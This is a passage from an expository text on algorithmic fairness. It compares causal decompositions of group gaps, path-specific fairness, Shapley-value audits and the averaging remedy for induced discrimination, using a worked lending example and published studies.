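| Situation | Approval rate | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 35.2% | |
| The bank treats these people as members of group 1 | 40.2% | 5 (direct) |
| They also have the jobs they would have had in group 1 | 56.2% | 16 (indirect) |
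| The actual members of group 1 | 59.8% | 3.6 (spurious) |

In symbols, the demographic parity gap E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ | A = 0] is the sum of

- E[Ŷ(1, M(0)) | A = 0] − E[Ŷ | A = 0], the direct effect
- E[Ŷ(1, M(1)) | A = 0] − E[Ŷ(1, M(0)) | A = 0], the indirect effect
- E[Ŷ | A = 1] − E[Ŷ(1, M(1)) | A = 0], the spurious effect

Each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once, so the parts sum to the gap. This holds for equations of any form, but the sizes of the parts depend on the order of the changes unless the model is linear.

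The last step compares two sets of people whom the bank treats alike and whose group membership gave them the same opportunities, so any difference in approval between them must come from region of birth. The groups differ by 20 points in region. Region adds 0.1 to approval directly and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 through jobs, for a total of 0.18, so the difference in approval is 20 × 0.18 = 3.6 points.

An analyst could do this with a full causal graph, but few people could draw one for a real loan file. The standard fairness model requires only a list of confounders and a list of mediators. The three-way split does not depend on arrows among the confounders or among the mediators. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that this model is compatible with any pattern in the recorded variables. It is therefore widely usable, but nobody can ever tell from the data that a variable is on the wrong list. The model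 also assumes that no hidden factor links the groups of variables, and any estimate from records depends on that assumption.

### What changes when the job path is justified

Even after the split, how much of the bank's gap is discrimination depends on which effects of group membership are unfair. If all of them are, 21 points are discrimination. If the bank can justify asking about jobs, only 5 points are, and the remedy is much smaller. The bank could replace the group term with that term's average value and approve with probability 0.225 + 0.4M + 0.1C. It would then approve 57.3% of group 1 and 37.7% of group 0. On this view, none of the remaining 19.6-point gap would be unfair.

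Suppose a regulator also decides that the bank should not use region of birth. The spurious effect is 3.6 points, but only 2 of them come from the region term in the bank's rule. The other 1.6 arise because people from some regions have better jobs, and the regulator has accepted the use of jobs. The unfair part is then 7 points, and the rule 0.275 + 0.4M removes it. An auditor who used only the three-way split would have had to count all 3.6 points as unfair, for a total of 8.6, or none of them, because the standard fairness model combines both paths from region into one spurious effect.

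Once the unjustified paths are closed, an institution may want to reduce the gap that remains. Zhang and Bareinboim propose that a deliberate preference for the disadvantaged group is "narrowly tailored", a phrase from US affirmative action law, if it lies between zero and the remaining gap. For the bank, that would allow a preference for group 0 of up to 19.6 points, and a larger one would reverse the gap.

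How much of a disparity counts as unfair can depend heavily on which mediators are judged legitimate. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examined mortgage applications in New York State in 2022 and found a 7.9-point racial gap in denials. About 1.9 points were direct and 6.1 came through financial mediators, the largest of which was debt relative to income. Lenders would be responsible for the whole gap if any effect of race is unfair, but for just under a quarter of it if the financial criteria are legitimate.

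In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024), confounders accounted for most of the gap in high incomes in one dataset. Of the 10.4-point gap, about 1.5 points were direct, 3.2 indirect and 6 spurious. A mortgage dataset had a gap of 4 points and a direct effect of 5.5. These figures are estimates, and the parts do not sum exactly to the gap in either dataset.

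A gap can also be smaller than the discrimination behind it. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) uses artificial hiring data in which liberals were hired 8.4 points less often than others. Their politics had a total effect of 2.7 points in their favour, which might reassure an auditor. But the direct effect was 11.7 points against them, and an effect of 13.5 points through one mediator offset it. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a more extreme case in which a direct effect of 81 points and an opposing indirect effect of 80 points left almost no gap.

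### Who decides which paths are fair

People have to judge whether a path is fair, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) leaves that judgment to an expert on the situation, which raises the question of who appoints the expert. A bank would say that employment is relevant. A critic who has in mind the prejudiced employers described by Kusner and colleagues would answer that the bank is passing on the employers' discrimination.

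Plečko and Bareinboim accept that the choice of which paths are unfair belongs to policymakers, lawyers and social scientists, and think the causal model gives them a common language with engineers. Using another criterion doesn't avoid the choice. Demographic parity treats every path as unfair, including the spurious ones, and a rule against using the attribute as an input treats only the direct path as unfair. Path-specific fairness requires people to state which paths they consider unfair, which at least lets others dispute their judgement.

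Cases are harder to judge when one mediator carries both fair and unfair influence. A stable job reflects both qualifications and employers' prejudice, and a bank that has only a yes-or-no employment record cannot separate the two. Chiappa and Gillam's correction helps when an earlier variable, such as a manager's reference, records where the unfairness entered. If no such variable exists, the people judging the path have to accept or reject both influences together.

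### How much influence a permitted path may carry

A second worry is that declaring a path fair could let the decision-maker use it in any way they like. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example in which an ordinary cut-off causes the damage. A company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. It trains a model to predict hiring from sex alone, and the model correctly gives women a score of 0.49 and men 0.51. The company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

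The same thing can happen along a path that everyone has agreed to permit. Suppose the bank treats its approval probabilities as scores and lends to everyone with a score of at least 0.5. Applicants with a stable job score at least 0.6 and the others at most 0.35, so only those with stable jobs get loans. The group term no longer changes any decision, so the direct effect disappears and a check for unfair paths would find nothing wrong. But the gap grows from 24.6 points to 44, and 40 of those points come through the permitted job path.

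Plecko and Bareinboim respond by limiting the permitted paths as well. Along such a path, the attribute's effect on the score must equal its effect on the real outcome. Applying a cut-off to turn the score into a decision may add to the effect under their standard of strong business necessity, but not under weak business necessity. If the bank's scores matched the outcomes it was predicting, the weak standard would limit the effect along the job path to 16 points, while the strong one would allow 40.

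They tested the idea on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, by imagining a court that accepted the indirect and spurious effects of race but not the direct effect. Race had no detectable direct effect on recorded reoffending within two years, but it did have one on the tool's predictions, which would break the court's rule. The indirect effect was smaller in the predictions than in the outcomes. Turning scores into yes-or-no predictions then changed all three effects. The change in the direct effect was a further breach of the rule, but the imaginary court had not said whether the indirect and spurious effects could change.

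This reply is only as good as the recorded outcome. If arrests reflect where the police patrol, the effect of race on recorded reoffending is already too large, and a predictor that matches it copies the bias. The limit keeps a model from being more biased than the records, but it cannot show that the records are fair.

### Age and other continuous attributes

All the definitions above compare two values of the attribute. This suits race or sex, as datasets usually record them, better than age, where an analyst would have to compare every pair of ages. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) uses rates of change instead.

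By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of a small change in age along the path A → M → Ŷ is the rate at which M changes with A multiplied by the rate at which Ŷ changes with M. On an unfair path, this product must be zero for everyone, at every age. On a permitted path, each rate in the prediction model must equal the corresponding rate in the process that produced the data, which is the same kind of limit that Plecko and Bareinboim proposed.

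The two requirements can conflict. For a forbidden direct effect of A and a permitted effect of M, Edström and colleagues prove that a predictor can satisfy both if and only if

∂²E[Y | A, M, C] / ∂M ∂A = 0,

so the effect of the mediator on the outcome must not depend on the attribute. Suppose previous offences predict reoffending more strongly in the young than in the old. A predictor that ignores age cannot then give previous offences the right weight at every age. The bank that gave extra points for jobs to one group would have the same trouble. Edström and colleagues call the condition a strong assumption in practice.

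Their method therefore allows a compromise. It first trains a neural network without constraints, then retrains it with two penalties, one for any response to the attribute along forbidden direct paths and one for any departure from the original responses along permitted paths. The second penalty matters because a model barred from responding to the attribute tends to shift the weight onto related inputs. In a simulation where two permitted inputs each had a true weight of 1, a network trained with only the first penalty gave them weights of roughly a half.

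On COMPAS data, Edström and colleagues forbade direct effects of race, sex and age and permitted effects through previous offences and the degree of the charge. All the constrained models lost some accuracy. The one with strong penalties of both kinds preserved the permitted effects best but retained slightly more of the forbidden ones. Its advantage is clearest for age, since they recommend ordinary comparisons for attributes with only a few values.

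### Are such policies worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on the paths and knew their effects exactly. They prove that a policy meeting path-specific fairness is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every decision-maker in a large class would prefer some other policy with no more places. In the college example, that other policy would both produce more graduates and admit more students from the disadvantaged group.

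The class consists of people who value an applicant's admission at

P(graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group, otherwise 0),

where λ is zero or positive and differs from person to person. More generally, the theorem assumes that

- everyone agrees which applicants are worth admitting at all, and how to rank applicants within a group;
- the values they place on applicants vary continuously, without many applicants tied at the same value;
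- the number of places is limited;
- the fairness criterion has to hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant.

Everyone ranks applicants from the same group in the same way, so if a policy rejects a stronger applicant and admits a weaker one from that group, everyone would prefer the reverse. An efficient policy must therefore admit everyone above some threshold in each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, the only remaining choice is how to divide the places between the groups. But the fairness criterion imposes a separate equation for each kind of applicant, and a single choice will satisfy several equations only by coincidence. "Almost always" means that populations where this happens are vanishingly rare among all possible ones, just as a randomly thrown dart almost never hits a given point.

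The result in the admissions example is worse than the theorem requires. Even if the committee objects only to the coaching path, closing that path forces the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, as counterfactual fairness did. If the application also recorded age, and age had no connection with race, the committee could select by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result depends on the committee knowing only each applicant's race and test score, which mixes preparation with coaching. If the committee also had a separate measure of preparation, changing race along the coaching path would not affect that measure, and a fair policy could admit students based on it. The result also depends on applying the criterion to each combination of race and score. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that versions applied to broader groups, such as the versions by Zhang and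 Bareinboim and by Nabi and Shpitser, need not lead to a lottery, though the wider theorem usually still applies to them.

The theorem itself is harder to dispute, but it does not show that causal fairness hurts everyone. It applies only to decision-makers who care solely about who gets in and who graduates. Someone who objects to race affecting an application through coaching, whatever the final numbers, is not among them and might refuse the alternative policy. The efficient policies also typically use race directly, by setting a different threshold for each racial group. The theorem shows that a better policy exists but not how much better it is, and in a particular case the difference could be tiny.

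Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather drop the constraint and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity as one of the aims. They admit that this is difficult too, because someone must still estimate the effects of each decision and find out what people want. It also shifts the moral argument from which paths are unfair to how large λ, the weight on diversity, should be.

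### The price of closing each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, find that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. They suggest that studies which found otherwise often used equalized odds, a criterion that a perfect predictor satisfies automatically. They also provide a way to identify which causal path is responsible for the loss of accuracy.

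They train a separate predictor for each combination of direct, indirect and spurious effects they might remove. The excess loss of an effect is the increase in error when it is removed. This increase depends on which effects have already been removed, so they average it over all six orders of removal. They then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by the excess loss, which shows how much removing each effect narrows the gap for a given loss of accuracy.

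Their main example uses 2018 US census data and a hypothetical government that predicts salaries in order to set them for new employees. Sex is the protected attribute, and the mediators include education, family status and job details. No constraint reduced the error. Removing the indirect effect reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. The hypothetical government chose to remove only the direct effect.

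The lending example shows the same pattern. Suppose the bank's present approval probabilities were the best possible predictions of repayment. Replacing the group term with its average would add about 0.0006 to the mean squared error and reduce the gap by 5 points. Switching to the region-only rule, which also closes the job path, would add a further 0.041 to the error and reduce the gap by another 16 points. Each of those 16 points adds about twenty times as much error as each of the first 5, mainly because the bank no longer uses what jobs reveal about applicants within the same group. A bank that wanted to keep the job path open could cite this as evidence of business necessity, provided that the repayment records were free of discrimination.

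## The view that discrimination lies in how the model uses its inputs

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness both depend on a causal graph of people's lives, and data can't always settle disagreements about that graph. On a third view, discrimination depends only on the decision rule. A bank discriminates if its model gives weight to group membership or to inputs that stand in for it. Auditors usually check this with feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs.

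The best argument for this approach is that anyone with access to a model can test how it uses an input by changing that input and running the model again. There is no such test for how an applicant's life would have gone as a member of another group. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, point out that a model's inputs cause its predictions, even if the model misrepresents cause and effect in the world. An auditor who studies only the model therefore doesn't need to account for hidden factors that affect both jobs and loans.

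The approach also fits a common idea of responsibility, that people are responsible only for what they decide. In the lending example, the bank decided that a stable job adds 40 percentage points to an applicant's chance of a loan and that belonging to group 1 adds 5, but it did not decide who got stable jobs.

Attributions also have a practical advantage, because computing them takes only the model and the applicants' data. Criteria such as equalized odds compare predictions with true outcomes, which, as Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, are often missing once a model is in use. For example, a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

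### The Shapley value

Most of these audits use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a game among the players. Here the players are the model's inputs. Imagine revealing one applicant's inputs to the model one at a time, and recording how much the average prediction changes each time. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. For input j in a model with p inputs, it is

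φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have this applicant's values and the other inputs take values drawn from the data as a whole. Filling in the other inputs this way gives interventional Shapley values. The conditional and causal versions fill them in differently and can give different results.

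Suppose a simpler bank sees only group and job, and approves applicants with probability 0.25 + 0.05A + 0.4M + 0.1AM. The last term is an extra 10 points for members of group 1 who have a stable job. As in the original example, half of all applicants belong to group 1, half have a stable job, and 36% are in both categories. For an applicant from group 1 with a stable job, the averages are:

| Inputs revealed | Average approval probability |
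|---|---|
| None | 0.511 |
| Group only | 0.550 |
| Job only | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.800 |

Revealing the group first adds 0.039, and revealing it second adds 0.075, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.057. The Shapley value for the job is the average of 0.250 and 0.214, or 0.232. The two values add up to 0.289, the difference between this applicant's 0.800 and the overall average of 0.511. Shapley values always add up to this difference.

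For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the order does not matter, and an input's value is its weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. In the original bank, which also uses region, group membership therefore contributes 2.5 points to the approval chance of everyone in group 1 and −2.5 points to that of everyone in group 0.

### The average attribution to the protected attribute

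The simplest audit averages the absolute Shapley value of the protected attribute across people. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) proposes this as a test of demographic parity. For comparison, the paper repeats the calculation after shuffling the attribute among the people in the data, which removes any information the attribute carried.

They tried the test on the COMPAS data. They had no access to the tool itself, so they trained a model to reproduce its low-risk ratings and audited that model. The average size of race's SHAP value was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for shuffled race. Being white made a low-risk rating more likely, and being African American made it less likely.

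Jain and colleagues similarly adapted equalized odds by comparing race's SHAP values for white and African American people with the same recorded outcome. They measured the average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other's. This distance was 0.100 among people who had not reoffended and 0.110 among those who had. When race was shuffled, the distances were 0.012 and 0.010.

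These results describe the copy, which had race as an input whether or not the original tool did. The copy may have used race to make up for information that only the original had.

The test is also not equivalent to demographic parity. Mougan and colleagues proved that the two agree for a linear model with independent inputs, but the inputs to real decisions are rarely independent. If the bank replaces its group term with the term's average, the attribution to group is zero for every applicant, but the approval gap is still 19.6 points because jobs and region are associated with group.

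### Dividing the gap among the inputs

In 2020 Scott Lundberg, one of the inventors of SHAP, and separately Tom Begley and colleagues proposed using Shapley values to explain the gap itself. In Lundberg's version, the auditor calculates each input's average attribution in each group and takes the difference. Since everyone's attributions add up to their prediction minus the same overall average, these differences add up to the demographic parity gap. For the bank's gap of 24.6 points:

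| Input | Weight | Difference between groups | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.05 | 100 points | 5 points |
| Stable job | 0.4 | 44 points | 17.6 points |
| Region | 0.1 | 20 points | 2 points |

The causal split of the same gap was 5 points direct, 16 through jobs and 3.6 from region. The attribution and the causal split differ over 1.6 points that begin with region and reach the decision through jobs. The attribution counts these points under jobs, because that is the input the bank uses. A bank deciding which part of its rule to change would find the attribution more useful, but it does not distinguish jobs lost to prejudice from jobs lost to geography.

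Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a statistical test of whether an input contributes differently to the outcomes of two groups. They applied the test to US census data on income, using five attribution rules related to the Shapley value. Under most of the rules, age and weekly hours penalised women and marital status penalised men.

They also warn that an input's share of the gap does not show who would gain from a change. Suppose income helps both men and women get a loan but helps men more. Giving it less weight would narrow the gap but lower both approval rates. If marital status instead helps men and hurts women, giving it less weight would narrow the gap and raise women's approval rate.

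Shapley calculations can be very slow for models with many inputs. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) instead retrain the model after removing an input or shuffling its values, and record how the gap changes. To save time, they train 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the inputs, and compare the models trained without a given input with the whole collection.

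In the Adult dataset, another set of census data on income, being recorded as a husband contributed most to the gap between men and women. Weekly hours also widened the gap, but removing them would reduce accuracy. In data on German borrowers, the length and size of the loan improved both accuracy and fairness.

Retraining a model without one input changes what the audit measures, because the new model can rely more on related inputs. A harmful input may then look harmless because others took its place. Little and colleagues acknowledge this problem for shuffling and suggest shuffling related inputs together. A Shapley value describes the model the bank is using rather than a retrained one.

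### Comparing whole distributions of attributions

Demographic parity can hold even when two groups succeed for different reasons. Suppose an employer adds a written-test score to an interview score. Group 0 does better on the written test and group 1 does better at interview, but the totals have the same distribution in both groups. A small change in the weights given to the two scores would favour one group.

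Mougan and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that equal outcomes are not the same as equal treatment. They define treatment as equal when a person's attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute. This is stricter than demographic parity. If the attributions are independent of the protected attribute, so is their sum, which determines the prediction.

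Their test works as follows.

1. Calculate the Shapley values of the audited model's inputs for a set of people whose group is known.
2. Train a second model, the "inspector", to guess each person's group from those values. It does not see the attribution to the protected attribute itself, so it looks for proxies.
3. On new people, measure how often the inspector gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
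4. If the AUC exceeds 0.5 by more than chance could explain, conclude that the model does not treat the groups equally.

In simulations with 10,000 people, the inspector's AUC rose when the audited model relied on an input related to group. It stayed near 0.5 when the data contained such an input but the model did not use it. Inspectors given the inputs themselves produced a false alarm in the second case.

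They then tested models trained on Californian census data from 2014. The AUC was 0.501 for randomly assigned groups and significantly higher for every pair of racial groups in the income task. The table compares some of their results with an inspector that used only the predictions, which amounts to a test of demographic parity.

| Prediction task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
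|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last two rows, the predictions revealed almost nothing about race but the attributions revealed a good deal, which an auditor who checked only the gap would have missed. However, a weak inspector could also miss unequal treatment. In one comparison, the AUC for the same audited model ranged from 0.634 to 0.821 depending on the type of inspector.

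A failed test may not be evidence of discrimination. Mougan and colleagues illustrate their idea with blind review of scientific papers, in which reviewers judge quality without knowing the author's country. But if papers from one country were better on average, the contribution of quality would differ between countries, and even perfectly blind reviewers would fail the test.

The same thing happens in the lending example if the bank approves applicants with probability 0.275 + 0.4M, which uses neither group nor region. Since 72% of group 1 and 28% of group 0 have stable jobs, an inspector would still reach an AUC of 0.72. The rule therefore fails this test, as it fails demographic parity, but it would satisfy path-specific fairness if the job path were justified.

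Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a definition that avoids this result. They require attributions to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same relevant characteristics:

P(attributions | relevant inputs, A = a) = P(attributions | relevant inputs, A = b)

If job status is a relevant input, the bank that uses only job status passes, since everyone with the same job status has the same attribution. A bank that penalised debt more heavily in one group would fail, even if a bigger reward for income offset the penalty. The definition is an improvement, but it requires someone to decide which inputs are relevant. Auditing the model alone was supposed to avoid a similar decision about which causal paths are fair.

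### Repairs guided by attributions

Attributions can also show whose predictions to change. Some existing methods equalise error rates by picking members of the advantaged group at random and making their predictions less favourable. Jain and colleagues would instead pick the people who gained most from the protected attribute. If two applicants both score 0.9, and race contributed 0.3 to one score and 0.1 to the other, they would lower the first.

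*FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) repairs the training data instead. It starts from "discriminative risk", which is how much a person's prediction changes when the protected attribute changes and all other inputs stay the same.

1. Match each person with the most similar person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome.
2. Use Shapley values to divide the person's discriminative risk, rather than their prediction, among the inputs, with the match supplying the unrevealed values.
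3. Wherever an input's share is at least 0.05, replace the person's value with the match's value.
4. Do the same for the other group, and retrain the model on the edited data.

In seven comparisons on five datasets, the method edited at most 1.6% of the training data and lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. The benefit varied widely. This table gives four of the comparisons, in percentage points.

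| Data and attribute | Discriminative risk | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, sex | 7.9 → 2.4 | 5.1 → 3.0 |
| COMPAS, race | 10.0 → 8.4 | 14.4 → 13.4 |
| Adult income, sex | 3.2 → 2.7 | 18.1 → 15.6 |
| Credit card default, sex | 2.3 → 2.1 | 3.4 → 3.1 |

To test whether the Shapley values helped, Zhu and colleagues made about as many edits using the matches, but chose at random which values to edit. On the German data, random choice reduced the risk only to 6.4 points, so the Shapley values made a large difference. On the Adult data, random choice did nearly as well as the full method.

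A rival method in the same tests removed all correlation between sex and the other inputs. It reduced discriminative risk in the Adult data to zero but left the gap at 18.2 points. Zhu and colleagues help to explain such results by proving that the gap cannot exceed the discriminative risk plus a measure of how much the groups differ in their other inputs. When the groups differ a lot, a model that does not use the attribute can still have a large gap.

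### Induced discrimination

The obvious fix, deleting the protected attribute and retraining, narrowed the gap in five of the seven comparisons tested by Zhu and colleagues. For race in COMPAS, it widened the gap from 14.4 to 20.7 points, which can happen if a model was using race to offset other inputs. Grabowicz and colleagues identified a less visible problem with deletion, which they explain by combining the causal and attribution traditions.

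They imagine a clerk who sets the interest rate on a loan at

Y = base rate − X₁ − A,

where X₁ is the applicant's relative salary and A is positive for white applicants and negative for others. The clerk ignores the applicant's neighbourhood, X₂. A lender now trains a model on the clerk's decisions and, to obey the law, leaves out race. If salary is unrelated to race and neighbourhood has a correlation of r with race (with both on the same scale), the model learns

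Ŷ = base rate − X₁ − rX₂.

The model charges people more for living in certain neighbourhoods, which even the prejudiced clerk did not do. This reproduces redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole districts because of who lives there, although nobody intended it.

### Three definitions

Grabowicz and colleagues define each kind of discrimination through a controlled direct effect (CDE), the change in a decision when one input changes and all the others stay fixed.

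- Direct discrimination occurs when the protected attribute has a non-zero CDE on the decision for some applicants and the law forbids that influence.
- Indirect discrimination occurs when another input has a non-zero CDE and its relationship with the attribute is not legally acceptable.
- Induced discrimination occurs when a new model changes the CDE of an input associated with the attribute, compared with the decisions it was trained on.

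In the loan example, moving to a neighbourhood with a higher X₂ had no effect on the clerk's rate, but it lowers the model's rate by r for each unit. This change in the effect of X₂ is the induced discrimination. The definition requires only that race be associated with where people live, not that race cause it.

This addresses the earlier worry that a decision-maker could use a permitted path without limit. A lender could argue that any input that predicts repayment serves a business necessity, and with enough legitimate-looking inputs, a model can reconstruct race very accurately. Grabowicz and colleagues limit each input to the influence it had before the lender removed the attribute. Plecko and Bareinboim's later limit on permitted paths, described above, is instead based on the attribute's effect on real outcomes.

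### The marginal direct effect and the averaging remedy

To put a single number on the attribute's direct influence, an auditor has to average the CDE over some set of people. The natural direct effect averages over the mediators people would have had as members of one group. Grabowicz and colleagues object that the result depends on which group the analyst starts from, and on whether the attribute causes the other inputs or merely goes together with them. They propose the marginal direct effect, which averages over everyone's actual inputs:

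MDE(a′, a) = E_X[ E(Y | X, A = a′) − E(Y | X, A = a) ]

For the bank that gives members of group 1 an extra 10 points for a stable job, the natural direct effect was 8 points, but it would have been 10 if group did not cause employment. The marginal direct effect is 10 points in both cases (5 points for every applicant, plus the extra 10 for the half who have stable jobs), so the auditor doesn't need to know the direction of the causal arrow between group and employment.

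Their remedy has two steps. First, train the model f on all the inputs, including the protected attribute, so that it has no reason to give the attribute's influence to a proxy. Then average the attribute out:

Ŷ(x) = Σ_a P(A = a) × f(x, a)

For each applicant, the lender calculates predictions under every value of the attribute and averages them, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Because the weights are the same for every applicant, the attribute cannot influence the result. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that the other inputs, taken together, keep the marginal direct effect they had in the full model.

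In the lending example, averaging gives the rule 0.225 + 0.4M + 0.1C. If the bank instead deletes the group column and fits a linear regression to its past approval probabilities, the weight on jobs rises from 0.4 to about 0.421 and the weight on region from 0.1 to about 0.104. The gap is 19.6 points after averaging and 20.6 after deletion. Deletion therefore removes only 4 of the 5 points of direct discrimination, because jobs and region act as proxies for group.

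The remedy can also correct inputs that already reflect discrimination. If an employer's prejudice has affected salaries, the lender can first average race out of a model of salary, then use the corrected salary in the loan model. When salaries are known, the method keeps each person's deviation from the model's prediction, much as Chiappa and Gillam's correction does.

Grabowicz and colleagues show that, for linear models, their version has a squared error at least as small as the path-specific one. In the earlier hiring example, where unfair paths added 6 points to the scores of group 1, Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific method takes 6 points from everyone in that group. If the groups are equal in size, averaging instead takes 3 points from group 1 and adds 3 to group 0. The two methods therefore rank applicants the same way, and the difference in error comes only from averaging making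 everyone's score 3 points higher.

### The experiments

Grabowicz and colleagues compared the averaging remedy with deletion and several established fairness methods, using logistic regression throughout. In the first simulation, a favourable outcome depended equally on X₁, X₂ and the protected attribute. They raised the correlation between X₁ and the attribute in steps from 0 to 1, with 30 samples at each step.

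As the correlation rose, deletion gave X₁ more and more influence, which is induced discrimination. Averaging kept X₁'s influence close to its level in the full model and produced a smaller gap between groups than deletion did. A method that enforces demographic parity made the opposite error by reducing the influence of X₁, a legitimate input, and became less accurate.

In the second simulation, only X₂ affected the outcome, so there was no direct discrimination to correct. X₂ had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute. The methods that enforce demographic parity or equalized odds still gave X₁ more influence as its correlation with the attribute rose. They used X₁ to offset the group difference in X₂ so that they could keep using X₂ for accuracy. Other methods offset the difference by using the attribute directly, which Grabowicz and colleagues call reverse discrimination.

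They repeated the comparison on three real datasets: COMPAS, with race as the attribute, and German credit and Adult income, with sex as the attribute. They exaggerated the bias in COMPAS by removing 500 African American people who had not reoffended. Averaging removed the attribute's influence and preserved that of the two inputs most correlated with it. Most of the rival methods achieved smaller gaps between groups, but each of them either used the attribute or changed the influence of a correlated input, and they were significantly less accurate.

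Averaging is meant to preserve influence, so it is not surprising that it did well on influence. The accuracy results are more independent evidence. The larger gaps count against the method only if one thinks a gap that comes through legitimate inputs is unfair.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes each input influenced past decisions as it should have. Suppose the clerk had practised redlining and set the rate at base − X₁ − X₂. A full model would learn this rule exactly and give race no weight, so averaging race out would change nothing. The lender would have to recognise neighbourhood as an unfair input and correct or remove it separately. Grabowicz and colleagues say that omitting such a step, deliberately or not, results in indirect discrimination, and that institutions need experts who understand how the decisions are made.

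The method needs less causal knowledge than the path-specific ones because it makes no assumptions about how the other inputs relate to the attribute. The lender still needs some causal knowledge to make claims about the clerk as well as the model. For such claims, Grabowicz and colleagues assume that the inputs and the attribute affect the decision, rather than the other way round, and that there are no unmeasured confounders.

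### What surveys say about explanation and fairness

Many people expect explanations to make models fairer. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that, of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also discuss fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), a review of the research, concludes that explainability strongly supports fairness. One of its examples is a study that used LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, to examine models that predict reoffending by juveniles. The study found that the models relied largely on static characteristics of the young people.

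That finding was useful, but the attribution alone did not establish that the models were biased. Someone also had to judge that static characteristics were a bad basis for the prediction. *Beyond XAI* is more cautious, reporting that numerous critics think many explanation techniques are inadequate for detecting bias.

Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025, go further and argue that no method that explains a model from the outside, after training, can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. One reason is that developers can manipulate explanations to understate the role of a protected attribute. Another is that whether reasoning is fair depends on what would happen under an intervention, which observational data cannot establish without causal assumptions.

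The second reason is weaker when an auditor can run the model freely, because changing an input and rerunning the model is an intervention. The auditor can then find out whether the bank's model responds to group membership without knowing anything about applicants' lives. But running the model cannot show whether group membership affected who got a stable job, and in the lending example that path accounts for 16 of the 21 points that group membership causes.

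## The view that race and sex cannot be treated as separable causes

The causal definitions all assume that an analyst can separate group membership from its effects. In the lending example, the graph has one point for an applicant's group, another for a stable job, and an arrow between them. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the same causal notion of discrimination in hiring experiments, algorithmic fairness criteria and US law. Some legal scholars and philosophers think this notion misdescribes race and sex. They hold that unequal schooling, work and policing are part of what it is to belong to a race in the United States. If so, neither "the same applicant with a different race" nor the claim that group membership causes 21 points of the bank's gap has a clear meaning.

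### No causation without manipulation

An older objection comes from statistics. In 1986 Paul Holland argued that only things that could be treatments in an experiment can be causes. In the framework he shared with Donald Rubin, the effect of a treatment on a unit u, such as a patient, is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

the outcome if u receives the treatment minus the outcome if the same u does not. A patient can take a drug or go without it. Holland thought that race fails this test, because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same unit. Talk of its "effect" would then only report an association. The slogan for this position is "no causation without manipulation".

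Timing is a further problem, because an analyst may hold fixed what came before a treatment but not what came after it. If race begins at birth, nearly everything on a loan application came after. Changing an adult's race would also require changing that person's past. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, compares this to asking how many people would have ridden the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead of Donald Trump, since much of the preceding campaign would also have had to go differently.

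Judea Pearl, the economist James Heckman and others reply that this confuses practice with theory, since a model can describe an intervention that nobody can carry out. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives what seems the best version of the requirement, which is that it must make sense for the attribute to vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could tell whether race caused a decision or was only evidence of whatever did.

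Even if an intervention makes sense, its result may not answer the question being asked. Weinberger discusses an imaginary experiment that alters a fetus's genes so that the child is born with a different race, understood biologically. A woman who was turned down for a job last week is not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as a different race, in which case she might never have applied.

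### What social categories consist of

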